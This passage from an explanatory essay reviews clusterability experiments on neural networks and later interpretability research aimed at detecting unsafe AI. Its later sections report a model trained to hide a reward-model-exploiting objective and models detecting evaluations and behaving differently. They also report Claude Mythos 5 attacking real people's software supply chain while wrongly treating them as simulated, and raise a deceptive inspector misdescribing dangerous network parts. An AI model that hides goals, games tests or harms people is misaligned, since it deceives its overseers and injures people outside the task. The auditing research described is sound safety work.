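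The results improved with dropout, a training method that randomly switches off neurons. All 10 networks trained on each of the first two collections, and 9 of the 10 trained on CIFAR-10, were more clusterable than every one of their shuffled copies. The researchers had thought dropout might make networks less clusterable, since it discourages a neuron from relying on only a few others.

The differences were small, however. For Fashion-MNIST without dropout, the average n-cut was 1.88, against 1.99 for the shuffled copies. With four groups, this means about 47% of a group's connection strength led out of it, compared with 50% in the copies, so a person who studied one group alone would miss nearly half of its connection strength. The 2020 study described the networks as "still rather monolithic".

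Filan and colleagues extended the tests in 2021, usually with 12 groups and 50 shuffled copies. Six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet photographs were each more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. This is encouraging because nobody had designed the training to produce clusters. But a statistically clear difference can still be tiny. ResNet-50's n-cut was 4.125, compared with 4.185 for its shuffled copies.

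Other results depended on the type of network and how it was trained. None of the small convolutional networks beat all its copies after pruning. A larger convolutional design trained on CIFAR-10 did so reliably with dropout and pruning. Without dropout, its average n-cut after pruning was 8.1, compared with 3.6 for its copies. The number of groups also mattered, as none of the 40 feedforward networks tested beat all its copies when the researchers divided them into only two groups.

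To find out where clusters come from, the researchers also trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks couldn't learn the labels and became no more clusterable than their copies. With 3,000 images and no dropout, they memorised all the labels, and all 10 were more clusterable than every one of their copies. Clusterability thus seems to come from learning rather than from gradient descent alone. But it doesn't show that a network has learned concepts people would recognise, because the noise contained none.

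### Training for clusterability

In his 2020 post, Filan wanted developers to regularise for transparency. He and his colleagues tried regularising for clusterability, using the eigenvalues from spectral clustering. Mathematicians have proved that if the k-th smallest eigenvalue is low, the graph can be divided well into k groups. In the four-neuron example, the second-smallest eigenvalue is 0.18, the same as the n-cut of the better division. Eigenvalues change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can reduce them. The researchers multiplied the second-, third- and fourth-smallest eigenvalues by 0.1 and added them to the training loss.

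The researchers first had to stop gradient descent from improving the score without making the network any more modular. In the networks they used, doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all the weights out of it could improve the score without changing what the network computes. They prevented this by rescaling the weights after every training step. The problem supports Shah's doubt that a network with a better score must make more sense to people, although the researchers could fix this case.

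They tested the method on feedforward networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. The table shows averages over 10 networks in each condition.

| Training | N-cut | N-cut of shuffled copies | Networks that beat all 50 copies | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.02 | 10.04 | 2 of 10 | 95.7% |
| Ordinary, with pruning | 7.11 | 7.43 | 4 of 10 | 93.4% |
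| Regularised | 8.93 | 8.14 | 1 of 10 | 95.9% |
| Regularised, with pruning | 5.51 | 6.31 | 7 of 10 | 89.6% |

With pruning, regularisation clearly made the networks more clusterable. The share of wrong answers rose from 6.6% to 10.4%, a large increase for such an easy task, though Filan and colleagues wrote that regularisation reduced accuracy only slightly. Without pruning, accuracy stayed about the same and the n-cut fell, but the networks were on average less clusterable than their own shuffled copies. Regularisation had changed the mix of large and small weights so that even random arrangements of them were easier to divide.

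This is weak evidence against Wei Dai's objection that training for understandability would be very hard and would reduce performance. It shows that developers can regularise for a structural quantity without asking people to judge the network. The researchers measured only clusterability and accuracy in this test, so it doesn't establish that the networks became easier to understand.

The researchers also tried a method that takes less compute and changes only the starting weights. They randomly gave each hidden neuron one of 10 tags, strengthened the connections between neurons with the same tag and weakened the others. Then they trained the network as usual. For pruned feedforward networks on MNIST, the n-cut fell from 8.88 to 5.75, while accuracy stayed at about 98%. But the groups may partly be left over from the random tags, so a low n-cut here is weaker evidence of how the network's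 computation is organised.

The special starting weights had little effect on convolutional networks. After pruning, none of these networks beat all its shuffled copies. The comparison with feedforward networks isn't quite fair, because the researchers had weakened connections between differently tagged neurons by only 20% in the convolutional networks, compared with 40% in the feedforward ones. Filan later wrote that the regularisation method didn't work for convolutional networks either.

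### Do the clusters do different jobs?

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether the clusters matter to what a network does. They clustered the neurons in two ways, by the weights between them or by how closely their activity matched across many images. They then divided each cluster by layer and compared the resulting groups with random groups of the same size from the same layer.

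The researchers looked for two signs that a group of neurons was specialised. A group is "important" if the network becomes much less accurate without it, which they tested by disconnecting the group and measuring the drop in accuracy. A group is "coherent" if its neurons respond to related things. One test of coherence used gradient descent to create an image that excited the whole group as strongly as possible. If a single image can excite all the neurons strongly, they probably detect related features.

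The researchers ranked each group against 19 random ones and combined the ranks into

Fisher statistic = −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ,

where n is the number of groups and pᵢ is a group's rank as a fraction, with low values for the most important or coherent groups. The statistic would average about 0.98 if clusters were no different from random groups. For importance, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.54 across the networks and clustering methods, so there were more highly important groups than chance would produce.

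But in 13 of 20 combinations of network and clustering method, removing a cluster's neurons did less damage on average, by the researchers' measure, than removing random neurons. Both results can be true if a few clusters are very important and many others hardly matter, because the Fisher statistic gives most weight to the best clusters.

The image test gave better results. In 16 of 20 combinations, clusters were on average easier than random groups to excite with one image, though often only slightly. The advantage was clearest in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 when the researchers clustered its neurons by activity, but there was little or no advantage when they used only the network's weights. Across all the networks, though, Hod and colleagues found no clear difference between the two kinds of clustering, which is encouraging for a check that relies on weights alone.

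The clusters did not specialise in particular classes, such as "cat" or "ship". In all 20 combinations, removing a cluster affected the classes more evenly on average than removing a random group. A cluster can still do a definite job, such as detecting a texture that many classes share, but it is harder to name for use in pseudocode if it isn't tied to particular classes.

Hod and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not identify what a group does or how groups relate. They proposed it as a way to find groups worth studying. The 2020 study had included a preliminary test of how groups relate, in which the researchers removed them in pairs. If a group mattered when removed alone but not once a later group was gone, the researchers guessed that all its information passed through the later one. They drew a diagram of these links for one network, but it did not show what information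 passed along them.

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) wrote that it was unclear whether clusters like Filan's corresponded to separate functions. They argued that two functions can share neurons but use different weights, so they looked for groups of weights instead. They froze a trained network, chose a task and trained a mask that kept only the weights the task needed. In image classifiers, they found weights that mattered for only one class, whereas Filan's clusters showed no such specialisation.

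Csordás and colleagues also found that networks tend not to reuse their parts. They trained a feedforward network to add two separate pairs of numbers. When they removed the weights it needed for the first pair, it still got the second pair right 94% of the time, so it had largely learned addition twice. This is a problem for Filan's hope that pseudocode could define an operation once and reuse it, because people might have to study several versions of the same operation.

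The masks connect weights to functions better than clustering does, but people must first choose a function and provide examples of it. This makes the masks less suitable for finding a dangerous function that nobody has thought of. Clustering doesn't require people to choose a function first, but they then have to work out what each group is for.

In the 2020 study, Filan and his collaborators suggested that clustering could help as a filter, but warned that people might overestimate a limited method and wrongly conclude that a system was safe. They said their work provided "almost no understanding" of what the modules did. The later tests identified some groups worth studying, but developers still couldn't use them to judge whether a network was safe.

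### What the CoinRun networks had learned

In the last experiments in the dissertation, Filan, Pavel Czempin and Adam Gleave used standard interpretability tools instead of clustering. They studied networks that predict rewards in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Each network received the picture before and after a move and had to predict a reward of 10 if the player had reached the coin and 0 otherwise.

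Filan was concerned about goal misgeneralisation, in which a system behaves as intended in training but later pursues a different goal. If an agent used one of these networks to decide what was worth doing, errors in the predicted reward could lead it to pursue the wrong thing. The networks seemed to have learned the task well. After 15 passes through the training data, one of them had an average squared error of 0.046 on new data, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average reward.

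The researchers created images that made the predicted reward as high as possible. These looked like coloured noise and often received predictions in the hundreds, although no real reward was above 10. When the researchers started from real scenes, the changes first appeared around the player and the coin. Based on these results, they tested the networks on random pixels and on edited versions of 16 scenes in which the player reached the coin. The table gives the average predictions of the first network and of another trained for 40 passes through the data.

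| Scene | True reward | Network trained 15 times | Network trained 40 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Player and coin moved to the left | 10 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Coin placed above the player, who jumps to it | 10 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Random pixels, different before and after | No coin | 7.3 | 40.1 |

A network that represented the distance between the player and the coin and used it correctly would have recognised a coin above the player. The researchers therefore looked for this distance inside the networks with linear probes, which are simple formulas trained to predict a quantity from a network's internal activity. Even when the coin was visible, the best probes had about half the error of always guessing the average distance.

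This doesn't prove that the networks lacked the information. Filan pointed out that a network could represent some unusual function of the distance that the probes would miss. The probes also averaged the activity over the whole picture, so they could miss information that depended on where the activity occurred. In a simpler task, where networks had to estimate distances between coloured dots, the error of the best probes was again about half that of guessing the average.

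The researchers then created more images with falsely high predictions and trained a new network to predict a reward of 0 for them. This corrected the error they had targeted, as the new network almost always predicted about 0 for random pixels. But the other error remained, and the network still predicted only 0.03 when the coin was above the player.

The tools partly worked as a filter. They helped the researchers find errors that the ordinary test data had missed, and a developer could have judged the networks "dangerous" and rejected them for those errors. But the researchers found the errors by running the networks on new scenes from a game in which they knew the right answers. This method would not reveal a system that behaves dangerously only when given the factors of RSA-2048, so the absence of further errors could not justify a verdict of "OK". Filan wrote that they still lacked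 "a solid understanding of how the networks actually work".

Filan took the results as a reason to doubt that networks represent recognisable features in simple ways, and to look for a new way to understand networks. The experiments support his conclusion only indirectly. They used small networks and a few tools, and the researchers did not test whether clustering would have explained the computation any better.

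In the dissertation's conclusion, Filan wrote that the work had "by no means established a new paradigm" for interpretability but had taken a step towards one. He thought the clusters played some role in how networks function, but that role was still unclear. He wanted better tests of specialisation, a better way to regularise for clusterability, and perhaps a graph built from something other than individual neurons. All his clustering experiments had used relatively simple networks, nearly all image classifiers. Large language models use a different design, the transformer, whose attention layers move information between words. Filan did not yet know how to turn those layers into a meaningful graph.

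## How do later interpretability agendas compare?

Filan's experiments left open how to train networks to divide more cleanly into parts and how to apply clustering to transformers. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues worked on both problems in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (2025). They adapted the clustering method of Filan and colleagues and thanked Filan for discussions and feedback.

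### Modules fixed in advance

Golechha and colleagues used a simpler measure than the n-cut. They divided each layer's neurons into modules and calculated

clusterability = (sum of squared weights inside modules) / (sum of all squared weights).

A score of 1 means that no weight links different modules. With k equal modules, random weights score about 1/k. Golechha and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this score from the training loss, so that gradient descent would concentrate the weights inside the modules. They assigned neurons to equal-sized modules arbitrarily and in advance, whereas Filan's eigenvalue penalty allowed any groups to form during training. They also tried starting from clusters that an algorithm found, but the advantage of these clusters disappeared during training.

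Without this pressure, networks hardly divided. When the researchers split an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier into two modules, it scored about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random weights. Filan's networks had also been only slightly more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

The new training method produced more specialised modules. One CIFAR-10 network with four modules could recognise deer with only one of them switched on, and failed with only that module switched off. Hod and colleagues had found no such specialisation in the clusters of ordinary networks. The researchers also removed every connection that a class did not need. For each of the 10 classes, the ordinary network needed 33% to 90% more parameters than the modular one, with an average of 61%.

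They then fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, on Wikipedia text while encouraging its feedforward layers to form four modules. By their count, about 30% of samples depended on all four modules in an ordinary version of the model, compared with about 1% in the modular version.

None of this reduced performance on the tasks they tried, which is better evidence than Filan's own results for the hope that transparency might require little loss of performance. But a smaller set of connections may still be hard to understand. The researchers came closest to identifying an algorithm in a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, the kind used to add hours on a clock face. Its modules were completely separate, and it seemed to use the same method that other researchers had found in an ordinary network.

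### Removing most of the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has so few connections that the network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons. The paper doesn't cite Filan, but its method resembles his plan to build transparency in during training.

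The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each one, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could perform the task with everything else frozen at its average activity. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled a circuit and left the rest of the network alone, performance on its task collapsed.

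One circuit chooses the quotation mark that ends a string of text in a program. One of its neurons detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Its pseudocode would only need to find the opening mark, read its type and output the same type.

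Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted two mistakes from this. A stray open bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model close a simple list with two brackets. A very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one. Both predictions were right, and long lists also caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. This is good support for Filan's central idea, because understanding the algorithm let the researchers predict which unusual inputs would make the model fail.

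Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Filan had agreed with Shah that even a 100-fold increase would probably be too much. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never approach the efficiency of ordinary ones, and they have not yet kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Interpreting a circuit took about one researcher-day, or roughly $1,000 at the salary Shah assumed. But the researchers did this for only three tasks, which they chose because the circuits looked simple. A capable model would have far more circuits, and they would be larger.

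Each of these circuits also explains only one task, and some of its neurons have other roles elsewhere. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) instead explains individual weights, and does so for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in ordinary ones. This is closer to the complete account Filan wanted, though a person would still have to combine the explanations into an algorithm.

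Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model as a readable counterpart to an existing ordinary one. They trained "bridges" that translate internal activity between the two models at each layer. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. They suggested building such counterparts only for important behaviours, such as deception. This would save a lot of computation, but developers would have to decide beforehand what to look for, and would need evidence that both models work the same way.

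*Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that interpretability should be a design principle for alignment rather than an auxiliary diagnostic tool. Filan wanted it to be both, since he hoped to train systems to be transparent and then use that transparency to diagnose the finished system.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Anthropic researchers tested that diagnosis in the 2025 paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a language model to pursue an objective that it would not readily reveal. The objective was to score well with reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training, even where those systems make mistakes. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which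 could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it.

The successful teams questioned the model, searched its training data and used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent the first network's internal activity using a few features at a time from a very large set. Someone then has to work out what each feature means.

The three teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success does not show that they needed to look inside the network. The test suits Filan's proposal, in which only the developers have to understand the system, because developers normally have both. However, the researchers planted the objective using documents in the training data, and an objective that arose by accident might leave no such evidence there.

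### Inspection before release

Anthropic has also used interpretability to assess the models it releases, and reports the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 introduced mechanistic interpretability audits, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* (2025). For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an automated pipeline to look for sparse autoencoder features that represent concepts such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). It regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training, according to *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the system card.

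Inspecting a model's active features resembles Filan's filter in its timing but gives a different kind of evidence. A feature that is active when a model deceives someone does not reveal the algorithm by which the model decides to deceive, and no one can notice the feature until it becomes active. If a network were waiting to see the factors of RSA-2048 before misbehaving, the relevant features might stay inactive in every transcript, whereas faithful pseudocode would include the check for those factors.

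It is unclear whether a finding about a model's internals has ever decided whether the model was released. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that Anthropic decides whether a slightly more capable model has crossed a risk threshold by gathering a lot of data and then making an intuitive judgement. He thought this usually led to good decisions and tentatively agreed that the risk of misalignment from Claude Mythos 5.2 was low, but he wanted to know what result on the biology tests would have triggered the next threshold. The same question applies to interpretability. Unless a developer states in advance which findings would stop a release, outsiders can't tell whether inspecting a model's internals works as a filter or only adds to the evidence.

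### Models that recognise tests

Behavioural tests have meanwhile become harder to trust. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term "evaluation awareness" for when models recognise a test and change their behaviour in response. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests also indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

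Testers can rarely be sure whether a model's good behaviour depends on detecting the test. In earlier tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they had detected the testing.

Filan's RSA-2048 example used a cue that nobody could fake. Real models seem to detect tests from more ordinary cues, some of which testers can remove. AISI has built a tool to do this by simulating realistic deployment. So evaluation awareness is probably easier to reduce than the problem Filan imagined, but it already affects tests of real models.

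Models can also mistake the real world for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test by tampering with software in their supply chain. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They therefore advised evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence when the model recognises that it is in a test.

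Inspecting a model's internals might reveal awareness that the model does not put into words. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated set of behavioural tests, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that internal signs of test awareness were connected to a choice the model made. The judge gave such a score to 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% of Opus 5.5's.

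cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, found it unclear what the 43% represented and complained that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair. A developer deciding whether to release a model mostly needs to know whether it would behave worse if it did not suspect a test.

### Full understanding or useful tools

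Researchers disagree about how much of a network they should try to understand. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compared the goal to a brain scan that would reveal a model's problems, and he wanted interpretability to detect most of them reliably by 2027. This closely resembles Filan's filter, but detecting most problems would not be enough to judge a system "OK" if it could cause a catastrophe.

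Gao and colleagues also aim to understand a model's computations fully. They hope that ordinary and sparse models share patterns, so that researchers who have studied a sparse model would know what to look for in a much larger one. They accept that this may fail, because more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description captures. Wei Dai expressed much the same worry with his image of spaghetti code.

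Google DeepMind's interpretability team has largely given up on understanding models completely. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), the team now picks measurable tasks connected to specific safety goals and checks its methods on today's models. Nanda drew on Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in a Claude Sonnet model, where simple activation steering had worked better than more complex methods. In activation steering, researchers add a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity and observe how its behaviour changes.

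The pragmatic approach fits Shah's view that partial transparency could help other safety methods even if nobody understood a whole network. It also lets researchers find out sooner whether a method works. But steering only shows what a model does on the inputs researchers try, so it doesn't give the assurance Filan wanted about inputs nobody had thought of.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, has kept that more ambitious aim. In *Returning to ARC*, its returning executive director, Paul Christiano, set out a plan to find mechanistic explanations of how a network behaves in training and use them to predict how it will behave elsewhere. Researchers can currently measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem, but can't calculate that rate by analysing how the model works. If they could, they might also be able to predict when a model would stop telling the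 truth, for instance because it is truthful only when it believes it is in training.

ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely because mathematicians and physicists have almost always found one eventually. The second is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it in the first place. Gradient descent finds the behaviour of neural networks, so perhaps it could find the explanations too. Christiano thinks the second assumption is less than 50% likely to be true, and puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

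ARC's explanations have to produce accurate predictions, whereas Filan's pseudocode has to make sense to a person. Christiano also wants to use the predictions to improve training, partly because detecting misalignment may not be enough. Developers may have no good way to fix a model they find is misaligned, and Christiano expects that delaying such AI for long will get harder. Filan's argument assumes that developers would at least hold the system back.

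### Trusted methods

Much of this research depends on AI to inspect networks. Gao and colleagues thought that the circuits of more capable models might be so large that people would need automated interpretability, in which AI systems help to find and explain a network's parts. ARC is hiring an engineer to automate as much of its research as possible with language models. Shah's estimate of the cost of understanding a network consisted entirely of salaries, so automation is an obvious way to reduce it.

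However, it conflicts with the rule in Filan's 2020 post, *An analytic perspective on AI alignment*, that no unverified machine learning system should analyse a network or interpret the results. Sparse autoencoders are themselves trained networks, and in cheema's account of the Mythos 5.2 audit, a judge model assigns the scores. An autoencoder may fail to learn an important feature, and a judge may misinterpret the features it is given. A judge similar to the model under review might share its faults.

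The rule matters less when people can check a result without trusting the system that produced it. Gao and colleagues used gradient descent to search for circuits, but they could test each circuit by disabling it, or by disabling everything else, and measuring the effect. Developers could likewise treat an AI system's explanation as a proposal to test. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their tests measured a circuit's faithfulness to the network imperfectly, and such tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. A deceptive system could also explain everything accurately except the dangerous part.

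Filan's demand for faithful pseudocode would make that omission easier to catch, because developers would notice any missing part when they compared the expanded pseudocode with the original network. The inspector could still describe the dangerous part misleadingly, so people would have to read the pseudocode themselves or have a system they had already verified read it. A weight-sparse model might be simple enough to verify first, but so far researchers have explained how such models do only simple tasks, such as choosing quotation marks and counting brackets.
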